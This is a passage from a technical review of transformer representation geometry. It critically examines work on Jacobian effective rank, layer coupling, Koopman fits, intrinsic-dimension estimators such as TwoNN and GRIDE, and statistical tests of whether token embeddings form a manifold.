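2. They wrote each average as J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, its Schur form. Q changes to a set of perpendicular axes, which may be complex, in which the matrix has only zeros below the diagonal. Λ holds the eigenvalues on the diagonal, and N holds everything above it. A normal matrix has N = 0.
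3. They multiplied N by a factor between 0 and 2, leaving Λ and Q unchanged.
4. They multiplied the altered matrices of all layers together and computed the effective rank.

The two-by-two matrix A is already in this form. Replacing its corner entry of 4 with zero keeps both eigenvalues at 0.5 but raises the effective rank from 1.002 to 2.

| Effective rank of the whole stack | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
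|---|---|---|---|
| N unchanged | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by random entries | 215.9 | 349.4 | – |
| Random axes in place of Q | 16.5 | 305.3 | – |

The figures for the unchanged networks differ slightly from the earlier ones, perhaps because this calculation builds the product from the first layer instead of the last. Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. Fernando and Guitchounts say that this largely dissolves the bottleneck, but that describes OLMo better than the other two. Llama's effective rank of 45 is still far below both the width of 4,096 and the ceiling of 512.

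The last two rows of the table are controls. Replacing N with random entries of the same total size raised the effective rank further, so the arrangement of N matters, not only its size. The random entries also fall on and below the diagonal, so this control changes the eigenvalues, although the researchers say it preserves them. In the two-by-two example, replacing the 4 with 2.83 in each off-diagonal corner keeps the total size but changes the eigenvalues from 0.5 and 0.5 to 3.33 and −2.33.

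Giving every layer random axes preserves the eigenvalues, but it raised OLMo's effective rank from 55.5 to 305, so OLMo's concentration depends on how the directions of different layers align. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, so most of its concentration does not depend on that alignment.

The researchers also applied the procedure to the update's Jacobian R and then added the identity back. The results were nearly the same, which they take as evidence that the residual connection does not cause the low rank. However, I + Q(Λ + N)Q* equals Q(I + Λ + N)Q*, so adding the identity changes only the diagonal. Both versions therefore scale the same N, and their results had to agree, apart from differences in the order in which the software lists the eigenvalues.

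Averaging the Jacobian over passages can also make a layer appear to remove disturbances that it preserves. If a layer multiplies a disturbance in some direction by +1 for half the passages and by −1 for the rest, the average Jacobian maps that disturbance to zero, although the layer preserves its size for every passage.

### A token without its text

The Jacobians in this study leave out the influence of other token positions. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each last-token state through an isolated copy of the layer with no other tokens, so the token's attention weight on itself was always 1. The resulting Jacobians are exact for the isolated layer but not for the layer in context. For example, if a head in the real model gives the last token 5% of its attention, the isolated version overstates the direct effect of a disturbance through that head twentyfold. The isolated version also misses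 how a disturbance redirects attention between tokens, and it gives the MLP block the wrong input.

Jaca and colleagues measured how attention across a text responds to small disturbances in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The Jacobian of attention over all N tokens is too large to store, so they estimated its largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose. This value exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly as √N. They divided the response to a disturbance into a part that passes through fixed attention weights and a part caused by changes in those weights. The second part disappears when a token puts all its attention on one token, as an isolated token always does. In real text, attention was spread widely enough that the second part did not disappear.

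They also followed small but finite disturbances to a single token. These grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, doubling the initial disturbance doubled its later size, as a Jacobian predicts. This proportionality fails when the disturbance is too small. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that disturbances of size 0.1 generally grew more in directions with larger singular values, while those of size 10^−10 grew by similar, very large factors in every direction because rounding errors dominated.

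### Block coupling

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed the Jacobians of layer updates in context, without the identity, in more than 30 language models. In trained models, but not untrained ones, the leading singular directions of one layer largely matched those of others, most strongly between neighbours. This seems to differ from the result of Fernando and Guitchounts, who found that the overlap between adjacent layers in Llama was 0.016, exactly what unrelated directions would give.

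Aubry and colleagues compare the input directions of one layer with the input directions of another, and output directions with output directions, while Fernando and Guitchounts compare the output directions of one layer with the input directions of the next. Suppose every layer's update responds only to disturbances along x and writes its response along a perpendicular direction y, so that R = yxᵀ. The layers are then perfectly coupled by Aubry and colleagues' measure but completely unaligned by Fernando and Guitchounts' measure.

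Most of the results for updates can be reconciled if neighbouring layers share both their input directions and their output directions. In Llama, each update's own input and output directions overlap by less than about 0.20. With shared directions, one layer's output must overlap just as little with the next layer's input, and the measured overlap without the identity was 0.019. In trained OLMo it was 0.060, and between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, which fits the finding that random axes destroy OLMo's concentration. The explanation fails for the full Jacobians of Llama's late layers, whose own input and output directions overlap by about 0.55, because shared directions would then make adjacent layers overlap by about as much. But Aubry and colleagues did not measure full Jacobians, and they used real contexts, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts used averages over isolated tokens.

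In the example with R = yxᵀ, a disturbance along x adds the same amount along y at every layer, so after 32 layers it has grown about 32-fold. If each layer instead added its output along x, the disturbance would double at every layer. *MSign* (2026), a paper about training instability, proves that the norm of the product of the layer Jacobians grows exponentially with depth when adjacent Jacobians are sufficiently aligned and their singular values are large enough.

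Aubry and colleagues also averaged their coupling score over pairs of layers and found that it predicts benchmark results across models, with an R² of 0.8. However, the score can be high even when the layers aren't aligned. It is 1 minus an error, which is the root-sum-square mismatch divided by the plain sum of the K leading singular values. If those values are equal and the layers' directions don't align at all, the score is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. The benchmark comparison used about a tenth of each model's directions, which is roughly 410 for Llama. The correlation could therefore partly reflect how evenly each layer stretches its leading directions. Their plots of individual layer pairs are better evidence of coupling because they show the matching directions directly.

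The same study measured how straight the depth trajectories are. To compute its line-shape score, the study rescales each of the L updates to length 1, adds them up, and divides L by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and a path of mutually perpendicular steps scores √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers. The average score was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. For a 32-layer model, 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.025 between pairs of updates. Training straightens the paths, but they remain much closer to a random walk than to a straight line.

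Aubry and colleagues suggest that coupling explains both this straightening and the exponential growth of hidden states with depth. They argue this by replacing each update with R_l h_l. In a layer that normalises its input, this product is close to zero even when the update is large, because lengthening a state does not change its normalised copy. The argument therefore does not explain the growth in such models.

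### Linear fits to whole paths

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits a linear rule to recorded states instead of differentiating the network. It pools pairs of successive states from all layers and many prompts, then finds the single matrix A that minimises the sum of ‖h_{l+1} − A h_l‖². The eigenvectors of A are called modes. The method approximates the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state. For example, the rule (x, y) → (ax, by + cx²) is not linear, but it becomes linear if x² is tracked as a third coordinate, because each step multiplies x² by a². Most systems, however, need infinitely many such coordinates.

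Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted one matrix of rank 100 to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the matrices predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 18% of its length. On five subjects the error was 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. They report that the fit explains about 99% of the variance in the interior layers, but almost none at the first layer and 73% at the last. An error of 10% gives a score of 99% on this measure, so predicting no change would also score 99% at any layer that alters the state by 10% of its length.

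The fit does not show that all layers apply the same rule. If the average states at successive layers are linearly independent, one matrix can send each of them exactly to the next, and for 36 layers that matrix needs a rank of only 36. A path that all prompts share could therefore account for much of the fit.

The modes contain information about the subject of the prompts. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's prompts into halves and fitted modes to each half separately. For 97% of subjects, the 50 strongest modes from one half were closest to those from the other half of the same subject. But they did not test whether the ordinary principal components of the states, which ignore the order of the layers, would match the halves equally well.

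Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* that late-layer updates in vision transformers occupied few directions. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, that paper's dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) of averaged states gave eigenvalues near the positive real axis, which indicates little rotation. This is consistent with the complex eigenvalues of the language models' Jacobians, because a Jacobian describes responses to disturbances in every direction, including directions in which recorded states never differ, while DMD describes only changes that occur in the data.

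### Sensitivity and the set of states

If the Jacobian of a smooth map has an exact rank of seven everywhere, the map's outputs form a set of at most seven dimensions. An effective rank of seven gives no such bound, because the remaining singular values may be small but nonzero, which still allows the outputs to vary in other directions.

The other tokens are a larger obstacle. Suppose the last token's final state is Ae + Bc, where e is that token's embedding, c represents the rest of the text, A has rank seven and B has full rank. The final states can then fill all 4,096 dimensions, even though changes to e move them in only seven. The products that Fernando and Guitchounts computed resemble A, but most of the difference between texts lies in c.

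States can also lie in a small set when the sensitivity rank is high. If every layer leaves its input unchanged, the Jacobian has full rank, but states that start on a line stay on it. When the rank is low, the directions in which disturbances survive can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, the map that traces the earlier closed loop (cos t, sin t, …, sin 2048t) has a Jacobian of rank one at every point, although the loop spans all 4,096 dimensions. Low rank at each state is therefore evidence about intrinsic dimension at most, not linear dimension.

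The directions that carry disturbances through the network don't have to be those in which states vary most. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat the path of one token as a system that receives the output of attention as an outside input at each layer. They prove that if the fitted linear dynamics are non-normal, the Koopman modes cannot all coincide with the principal components of the states, because principal components are perpendicular to one another and the modes are not. The two can still be close, but in an experiment on a task that requires a model to work out which person in a sentence receives something, principal components predicted the effect of removing directions from the hidden state better than Koopman modes did. Both did better than random directions.

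## Estimates of intrinsic dimension and what they measure

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's hidden states is the number of coordinates needed to locate them. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between recorded states. The layer's sensitivity to disturbances is a poor guide to it. For language models, the estimates mostly fall between 10 and 30, in spaces of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. These estimates are the main evidence for claim 2, that states lie near a curved manifold of low intrinsic dimension, but two papers from 2026 argue that they measure something else.

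### Two nearest neighbours

The most common method, TwoNN, uses the distances r1 and r2 from each point to its nearest and second nearest neighbours. It assumes that the points are a random sample from a d-dimensional manifold and that their density is nearly constant within each small neighbourhood.

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If a point's second-nearest neighbour is at distance r2, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The distance r1 to the nearest neighbour is therefore less than r2/x, and the ratio μ = r2/r1 exceeds x, with probability x^−d. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a curve, where d = 1, but for only about one point in a million in 20 dimensions.

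The density of μ is then dμ^−(d+1). If the n points are independent, the log-likelihood is n ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ_i, and its derivative, n/d − Σ ln μ_i, is zero at

d = n / Σ ln(r2/r1).

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.02, 1.10, 1.03 and 1.08. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 0.270, so the estimated dimension d is 5/0.270, or about 18.5. The standard error is roughly d/√n, where n is the number of points. For this estimate, that is about 8 with five points and 0.2 with 10,000. The formula uses only ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change the estimate.

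When the intrinsic dimension d is high, estimates of it come out too low because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. If 10,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the point nearest to the centre is typically about 60% of the way to the edge. For most other points, part of the neighbourhood lies outside the ball and contains no points, so the number of neighbours within distance r grows more slowly than r^d. The dimension of the surrounding space hardly matters. When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from a 50-dimensional ball, the estimates were about equally low whatever the ambient dimension.

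### Larger neighbourhoods

The maximum-likelihood estimator, or MLE, extends the same reasoning to the distances T_1, …, T_k from a point to its first k neighbours:

d = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ_i ln(T_k/T_i) ]^−1, with i running from 1 to k − 1.

With k = 2, averaging the logarithm over all points gives TwoNN again.

A third method, GRIDE, compares the distances r_k and r_2k from a point to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours. The ball of radius r_2k holds twice as many points as the ball of radius r_k, so it should have about twice the volume. In d dimensions, that gives (r_2k/r_k)^d ≈ 2, or d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r_2k/r_k). If the 64th neighbour is 4% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 17.7. The full method maximises the exact likelihood of the ratios, which for k = 1 is the TwoNN likelihood.

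The choice of k sets the range of distances that the estimate describes. Noise can hide a low dimension at short distances, and the curvature of the manifold can distort the estimate at long ones. Researchers therefore try several values of k and look for a range over which the estimate stays nearly constant.

### The rise and fall across layers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues applied TwoNN to transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. At every layer, they averaged each input's hidden states over its positions to get one vector per protein or image. In the protein models, the estimated dimension rose within the first third of the layers to about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, respectively. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more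 than half of the network, and rose again at the end. In the image models, the estimate peaked between 25 and 32. In the two larger ones, it then dipped to 22 at about 40% of their depth and formed a second, shallower peak.

Training produced these profiles of intrinsic dimension across layers. The largest image model's profile was flat before training, then developed its first peak early and its dip later. In the protein models, distances between representations matched biological relatedness best in the layers with low intrinsic dimension. There, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant relatives, with close relatives excluded from the count, compared with about 40% in the last layer. In a preliminary look at language, Llama 2 70B had a less regular profile, with three peaks and two dips.

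The standard profile of intrinsic dimension across a language model's layers comes from *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). They applied GRIDE to the last-token states of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, using models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions each. The inputs were 20-word sequences, in five sets of 10,000 from each of three text collections. The estimates were in the tens or below. In four models, the estimates began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the last layer, which in OLMo was as high as the first.

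As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into sequences, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimates for shuffled text stayed low throughout the middle layers. In a second control, they followed Pythia through training and found that the estimates grew and the profile became more peaked. They describe the peak as absent in untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint they list is from step 512 of 143,000, after a little training.

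A weakness of the first control is that Cheng and colleagues chose k by eye for each model and collection, often with different values for real and shuffled text. For Mistral on one collection, they used 128 for real text and 256 for shuffled text, and for OLMo on another, they used 32 and 8. Halving or doubling k barely changed the profiles they checked, so these differences probably don't explain the missing peak, but a comparison at one fixed k would have been cleaner.

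Cheng and colleagues also tested what the states at the peak contain. At about the layer where the peak began, small classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length or particular words from the state. Classifiers for detecting swapped words or implausible sentences neared their best accuracy within the peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak is where the model first forms an abstract analysis of the text. But Valeriani and colleagues had located the most meaningful states in the dip after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

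Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. Across 15 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). But the 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent and the p-value is too low.

### Six models near 20

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) makes the boldest use of such estimates, as partial evidence for the hypothesis that the states at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold. Mabrok estimated the dimension for six models on Wikipedia text, using about 1,800 states per layer, taken from every position in the text instead of only the last.

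| Model | Ambient dimension | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks stay between 19 and 22 while the ambient dimension nearly triples. But an estimator returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. Mabrok proposes checking whether the estimate changes a lot with the size of the neighbourhood, in which case the states do not lie on a single manifold. MLE uses larger neighbourhoods than TwoNN, and its peaks are 20 to 39% higher. Mabrok attributes the gap to a known bias of MLE in small samples. That may be right, but a dimension that changes with scale would also produce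 a gap, and telling the two apart would require estimates over a range of scales.

Mabrok also reports that only about 0.001% of the variance in a small neighbourhood lies outside its leading flat directions, and takes this as a sign of low curvature. The figure depends on how many neighbours and directions are used. For example, any 21 points lie exactly in a flat 20-dimensional space, however curved the set they come from.

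A manifold has the same dimension at every point, and local estimates test this more directly than a single estimate for the whole layer. *Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 token states from the last layer of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. The estimates varied widely from token to token, which makes a single figure for the layer hard to interpret. This spread does not prove that the dimension itself varies, because sampling error accounts for a spread of about 9% with 128 points, and differences in density or noise could add more.

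The same measure also responds to training. After fine-tuning on a collection of dialogues, the local estimates fell by 1.19 standard deviations for unseen dialogues from that collection, but changed by 0.1 or less for Reddit comments and Wikipedia. In another experiment, small transformers learned addition modulo 197 from part of the addition table. Some of them memorised their examples and only much later began to solve new ones. In those runs, the mean local estimate on the training examples fell at about the time that accuracy on new ones began to rise. These results make the estimate useful for monitoring training, even if it isn't a true dimension.

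### How repeated words change the estimate

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimate of intrinsic dimension depends heavily on how many different words the texts end with. They took four-sentence passages from Wikipedia and cut each off at a noun in the fourth sentence, so the last-token state belonged to that noun. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

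States of the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster. With m = N/n passages per noun, each state has m − 1 others that end in the same noun. Osman and colleagues use GRIDE and write k for the farther of its two neighbours, so k = 128 means a comparison of the 64th and the 128th. If the clusters are tight, counting is enough to tell where these neighbours lie:

| Different nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
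|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 78 | More than 128 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 79 to 156 | 64 to 127 | Same noun | Another noun |
| 157 or more | Fewer than 64 | Another noun | Another noun |

The estimate in the first row describes how context changes the state of a single word (Osman and colleagues call this the local regime), while the estimate in the last row describes how different words lie relative to one another (the global regime). The switch from local to global begins when m = k, or n = N/k, which is about 78 nouns for N = 10,000 and k = 128.

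In the middle row, the ratio is between distances to neighbours in two different clusters. If the 64th neighbour is in the point's own cluster at distance 5 and the 128th is in the other cluster at distance 10, GRIDE's formula gives a dimension of ln 2 / ln 2 = 1, whatever the dimension of the clusters or of their arrangement.

The measurements follow the counting rule closely. Osman and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves coincided and the switch came at the predicted point, with no fitted parameters. The same was true of the switch in seven other models, with MLE in place of GRIDE, and with a mixture of word classes. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a state's m − 1 nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. By the last layers, this share had fallen to 20–40% in the most varied datasets,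 still far above chance.

The rule explains why nouns and prepositions changed places between two samples. With k = 128, nouns in the first sample had higher estimates than prepositions at nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns are richer in meaning, because the sample contained more than 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four passages each, and only about 43 prepositions, with more than 200 each on average. The estimate for nouns therefore measured differences between nouns, while the estimate for prepositions mostly measured how each preposition varies with its context. Osman and colleagues then took 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, so that both estimates measured variation with context. Prepositions then had the higher estimates.

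Within the local regime, estimates were higher for datasets with fewer nouns, which had more passages per noun. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more passages reveal more of the ways context can change a noun. The estimators' usual bias would have the same effect. With 200 passages per noun, the 128th neighbour is close to the far side of the cluster, where the edge lowers the estimate. The edge has less effect with 10,000 passages because the 128th neighbour is much closer.

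Ordinary text mixes the two regimes. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so about 500 of 10,000 random sequences end in it, and the 64 nearest neighbours of each of their states can all come from other sequences ending in "the". When a word ends only three sequences, nearly all the neighbours of their states come from sequences ending in other words. Cheng and colleagues' profiles average over both kinds of state. But their shuffled text has the same word frequencies as the original, so word frequency does not explain why the shuffled text lacks the peak. Osman and colleagues found a peak in the middle layers in both regimes. For datasets near the switch, they also found a second, sharper peak in the last layers and attribute it to the switch.

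### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer go further and argue that the rising part of the profile is impossible, because a Lipschitz map can lower the dimension of data but cannot raise it. A map is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Such a map sends the ball of radius r around a point into the ball of radius Lr around the point's image, so the second ball holds at least as large a share of the outputs as the first holds of the inputs. If the share of inputs shrinks as r^m when r approaches zero, the share of outputs cannot shrink any faster, so the outputs have dimension at most m.

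Linear maps, normalisation and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and so is attention when its inputs are bounded. Schulte and Rügamer conclude from this that the pointwise dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. But when they ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the GRIDE estimates for the last-token states rose in the early layers. A consistent bias could make every estimate too low but could not turn a falling sequence into a rising one, so they argue that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

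The conflict would remain even if the data lay on several separate manifolds, because the theorem applies to each one separately. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, the estimates rose across layers even for images of a single class.

For language models, however, their own proof that hidden states have dimension zero undermines this argument. If the dimension is zero at every layer, it never rises, so the theorem holds trivially. Any positive estimate is then, strictly speaking, wrong at every layer.

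### Dimension over a range of distances

A set of dimension zero can look higher-dimensional at larger distances. For example, in a large square grid of points one unit apart, a circle of radius 5 around a grid point contains 81 points and a circle of radius 10 contains 317. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 3.9, close to the factor of 4 for a surface, so the grid is effectively two-dimensional at these scales.

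The finest available scale is not always the best one. TwoNN would fail on the same grid, because every point away from the edge has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The logarithm of the ratio of those distances is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite dimension.

A Lipschitz map can raise the dimension measured over a range of distances. For example, if 50 points are scattered at random on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, neighbours are about 0.01 apart. That is ten times the width, so the points look like a line and the estimate is near 1. A linear layer that multiplies the width by 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The strict dimension is 2 before and after, as the theorem requires. The estimate changes because the strip's width was smaller than the distance between neighbours before the layer and is larger after it.

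### What the last token receives from the others

The theorem also requires each layer's states to be a function of the previous layer's states. This is true of the whole-sequence state but not of the last-token state, which Schulte and Rügamer measure in language models.

Suppose every text has two tokens. The second is always the same, and the embedding of the first can be anywhere on a two-dimensional surface. At the start, all texts have the same last-token state, so the set of these states has dimension 0. If attention adds the first token's vector to the second's, the last-token states cover a copy of the surface and have dimension 2. Every map here is Lipschitz, and the set of whole-sequence states has dimension 2 throughout.

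The theorem does bound the dimension of the last-token states by that of the whole-sequence states. Selecting one position from the whole-sequence state is itself a Lipschitz map, so the last-token states at any layer have at most the dimension of the whole-sequence states at earlier layers. If each of 20 tokens could vary independently in m dimensions, this bound would be 20m, which leaves ample room for the last-token dimension to rise.

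Real models start out much like the example. Before the first layer, all sequences of the same length that end in the same word have the same last-token state, and only attention can separate them. Schulte and Rügamer also measure vision transformers, using the states of a "class" token that starts as the same vector for every image. These states have dimension zero at the input, so their dimension must rise if they later vary continuously across images.

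Schulte and Rügamer note in their discussion of language models that each state depends on all earlier positions, but they do not reconcile this with the theorem in the appendices. One appendix covers whether attention is Lipschitz. In another, they define each state as a function of the entire prompt, but only to prove that the dimension is zero. The paper does not address dimension over a range of distances.

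The argument does hold for convolutional image networks, where each layer's full output determines the next layer's. Estimates rose in those networks too, so they cannot be measuring strict dimension there, and something like the widening strip must explain the rise. The argument also exposes a problem in Mabrok's theory, which defines the layer update for the last position as a smooth, invertible map from one layer's manifold to the next. Such a map preserves dimension exactly, so the theory rules out the rise and fall that Mabrok reports as support for it.

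### Distances that grow by equal amounts

The estimated dimension can rise without an increase in the strict dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to changes in the distances between states. Distances to near and far neighbours all grew with depth, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts. If a state's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, for example, its contribution corresponds to a dimension of 1/ln(11/10), or about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises that figure to about 20.5. In later layers the farther distances grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

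Schulte and Rügamer consider the likely cause of this growth to be the length of the state vectors, which increased in step with the distances between neighbours. The ambient dimension could not be responsible, since it was 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine between the states of different prompts hardly changed with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

Longer states alone cannot explain the peak. If every state doubled in length, distances of 10 and 11 would become 20 and 22, and the estimate would stay at 10.5. For the estimate to rise, near distances have to grow by a larger proportion than far ones. Valeriani and colleagues also found a peak in states recorded just after a normalisation step, which removes most differences in length.

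New information from the context would raise the estimate. Suppose attention adds a different vector to each prompt's last-token state, and each added vector is perpendicular to the existing states and to the other added vectors. If each added vector has a squared length of 150, every squared distance between states grows by 300. Distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and about 20.5, and the estimate rises from 10.5 to 39. Here the estimate rises because the states now differ in directions in which they used to agree, which is a real change in their geometry. This explanation fits the low estimates for shuffled text if such text gives the model less context to add.

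Schulte and Rügamer also compared the estimates with the von Neumann entropy, a measure of spread equal to the logarithm of the effective rank. Across the layers of all three language models, the entropy rose and fell in much the same pattern as the estimates. They propose interpreting the profiles as a measure of how widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

Linear and intrinsic dimension can rise and fall together from layer to layer and still differ a hundredfold, as they did in the larger Pythia models that Lee and colleagues studied. One measure can therefore indicate how the other changes across layers, but not its actual values.

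### Low estimates from a flat cloud

A flat cloud of points can also produce this gap, so states that fill 1,000 straight directions but have an estimated intrinsic dimension of a few tens need not lie on a curved manifold, though the gap is often taken as a sign that they do. One example is a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions whose i-th direction has variance i^−1.5. About 1,200 directions hold 99% of the variance, but by a rough calculation, TwoNN applied to 10,000 points from this distribution gives a dimension of about 35. The strict dimension is 4,096, and the estimate is much lower because most directions have too little variance to affect which points are neighbours.

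The estimates do rule out variance spread evenly across all directions. With equal variance in all 4,096 directions, a similar calculation gives an estimate of about 400 for 10,000 points. Severe bias makes this only a tenth of the true dimension, but it is still more than ten times the estimates for language models. The distances between real states therefore vary far more than they would in an evenly filled space, and a modest number of directions or coordinates must account for most of that variation.

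Differences between layers are also informative if the texts, sample size and scale stay the same, as they do for the peak in estimated dimension in the middle layers. This peak appears in many models and in both of Osman and colleagues' regimes, grows with training, and nearly vanishes when the words are in random order. Around those layers, the last-token states of different texts move apart in many directions at once.

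GPT-2 medium needed 256 directions to keep its predictions roughly intact, so an intrinsic dimension estimate of 20 does not count the directions a model uses. The estimate also cannot distinguish a curved manifold from an uneven flat cloud or a collection of clusters, because all three can give the same ratios of distances. Distinguishing them requires tests that can reject the manifold hypothesis, and such tests have rejected it for token embeddings.

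## Statistical tests of whether token embeddings form a manifold

A language model starts from token embeddings, one learned vector for each entry in its vocabulary. A test of whether these vectors lie on a manifold must be able to reject that hypothesis, and most methods in this literature cannot. UMAP, a popular program for plotting high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, fits a manifold to any set of points. Estimators of intrinsic dimension always return a number, whether or not the points lie on a manifold.

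### What makes the hypothesis testable

Without further conditions, no finite sample could refute the manifold hypothesis, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, including GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings, if its length and curvature are unrestricted. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) therefore tests whether the data lie close to some manifold of a given dimension with volume at most V and reach at least τ. Its algorithm takes random samples and reports either that such a manifold exists under somewhat looser bounds, or that none exists under somewhat stricter ones. The paper does not give the constants that determine how much looser or stricter these bounds are, and *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) points out that this makes the test impossible to use in practice.

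The reach of a set is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5, because its centre is equally far from all its points. Sharp bends lower the reach, and so do places where different parts of the set pass close to each other. The helix whose turns lie 0.245 apart has a reach of about 0.12, although it bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 1. Two crossing lines have a reach of zero, because points arbitrarily close to the crossing are equally far from both lines.

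Robinson and colleagues also test a weaker hypothesis, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. This is a space that looks, near every point, like the product of a base and a fibre, with the same kind of fibre everywhere. For example, a long ribbon has its length as the base and its width as the fibre. It looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the base might hold the meaningful differences between tokens and the fibre noise. Every manifold is also a fibre bundle, with a single point as its fibre, so rejecting the fibre bundle hypothesis is the stronger result.

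### Counting neighbours

The test that Robinson and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 examines one token at a time:

1. Measure the distance from the token to every other token in the vocabulary.
2. Count the tokens within radius r, for increasing values of r.
3. Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a d-dimensional manifold with evenly spread tokens, the count grows roughly as r^d, so the slope is the dimension.
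4. Look for a change of slope at a smaller radius and another at a larger one, and compute how likely each would be by chance.
5. If a slope changes in either direction with a p-value below 0.001, reject the manifold. If it rises, reject the fibre bundle too.

For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, so the number of neighbours quadruples as the radius grows from 3.8 to 3.9.

A fibre bundle allows the slope to fall, because the ball may have outgrown the fibre, as it does on the ribbon, but it does not allow the slope to rise. A rise can occur where a thin piece is attached to a thicker one. For a point on a thread tied to a solid ball, for example, the count first grows as r, then much faster once the radius reaches the solid ball. Robinson and colleagues illustrate both violations with the token "$" in GPT-2, whose slope changes at a radius of 3.8 and rises at 4.0, although neither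 change is significant at the 0.001 level.

### Results for four models

Robinson and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model trained for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the table below, the number of rejections expected by chance is 0.001 times the number of tokens.

| | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
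| Manifold rejected | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Chance rejections at 0.001 | 50 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Fibre bundle rejected, smaller radius | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fibre bundle rejected, larger radius | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Median dimension, smaller radius | 389 | 4,096 | 48 | 108 |
| Median dimension, larger radius | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The tests reject the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models. They reject the fibre bundle hypothesis at no token in Pythia and at a single token, "pax", in Llemma.

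Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing. Correcting for the size of the vocabulary would leave almost no false rejections, but in every model the number of rejections is close to what an uncorrected test would produce if all the tokens were regular. The correction may have covered only the several tests on each token, in which case most of the 195 tokens reported as irregular could be false positives.

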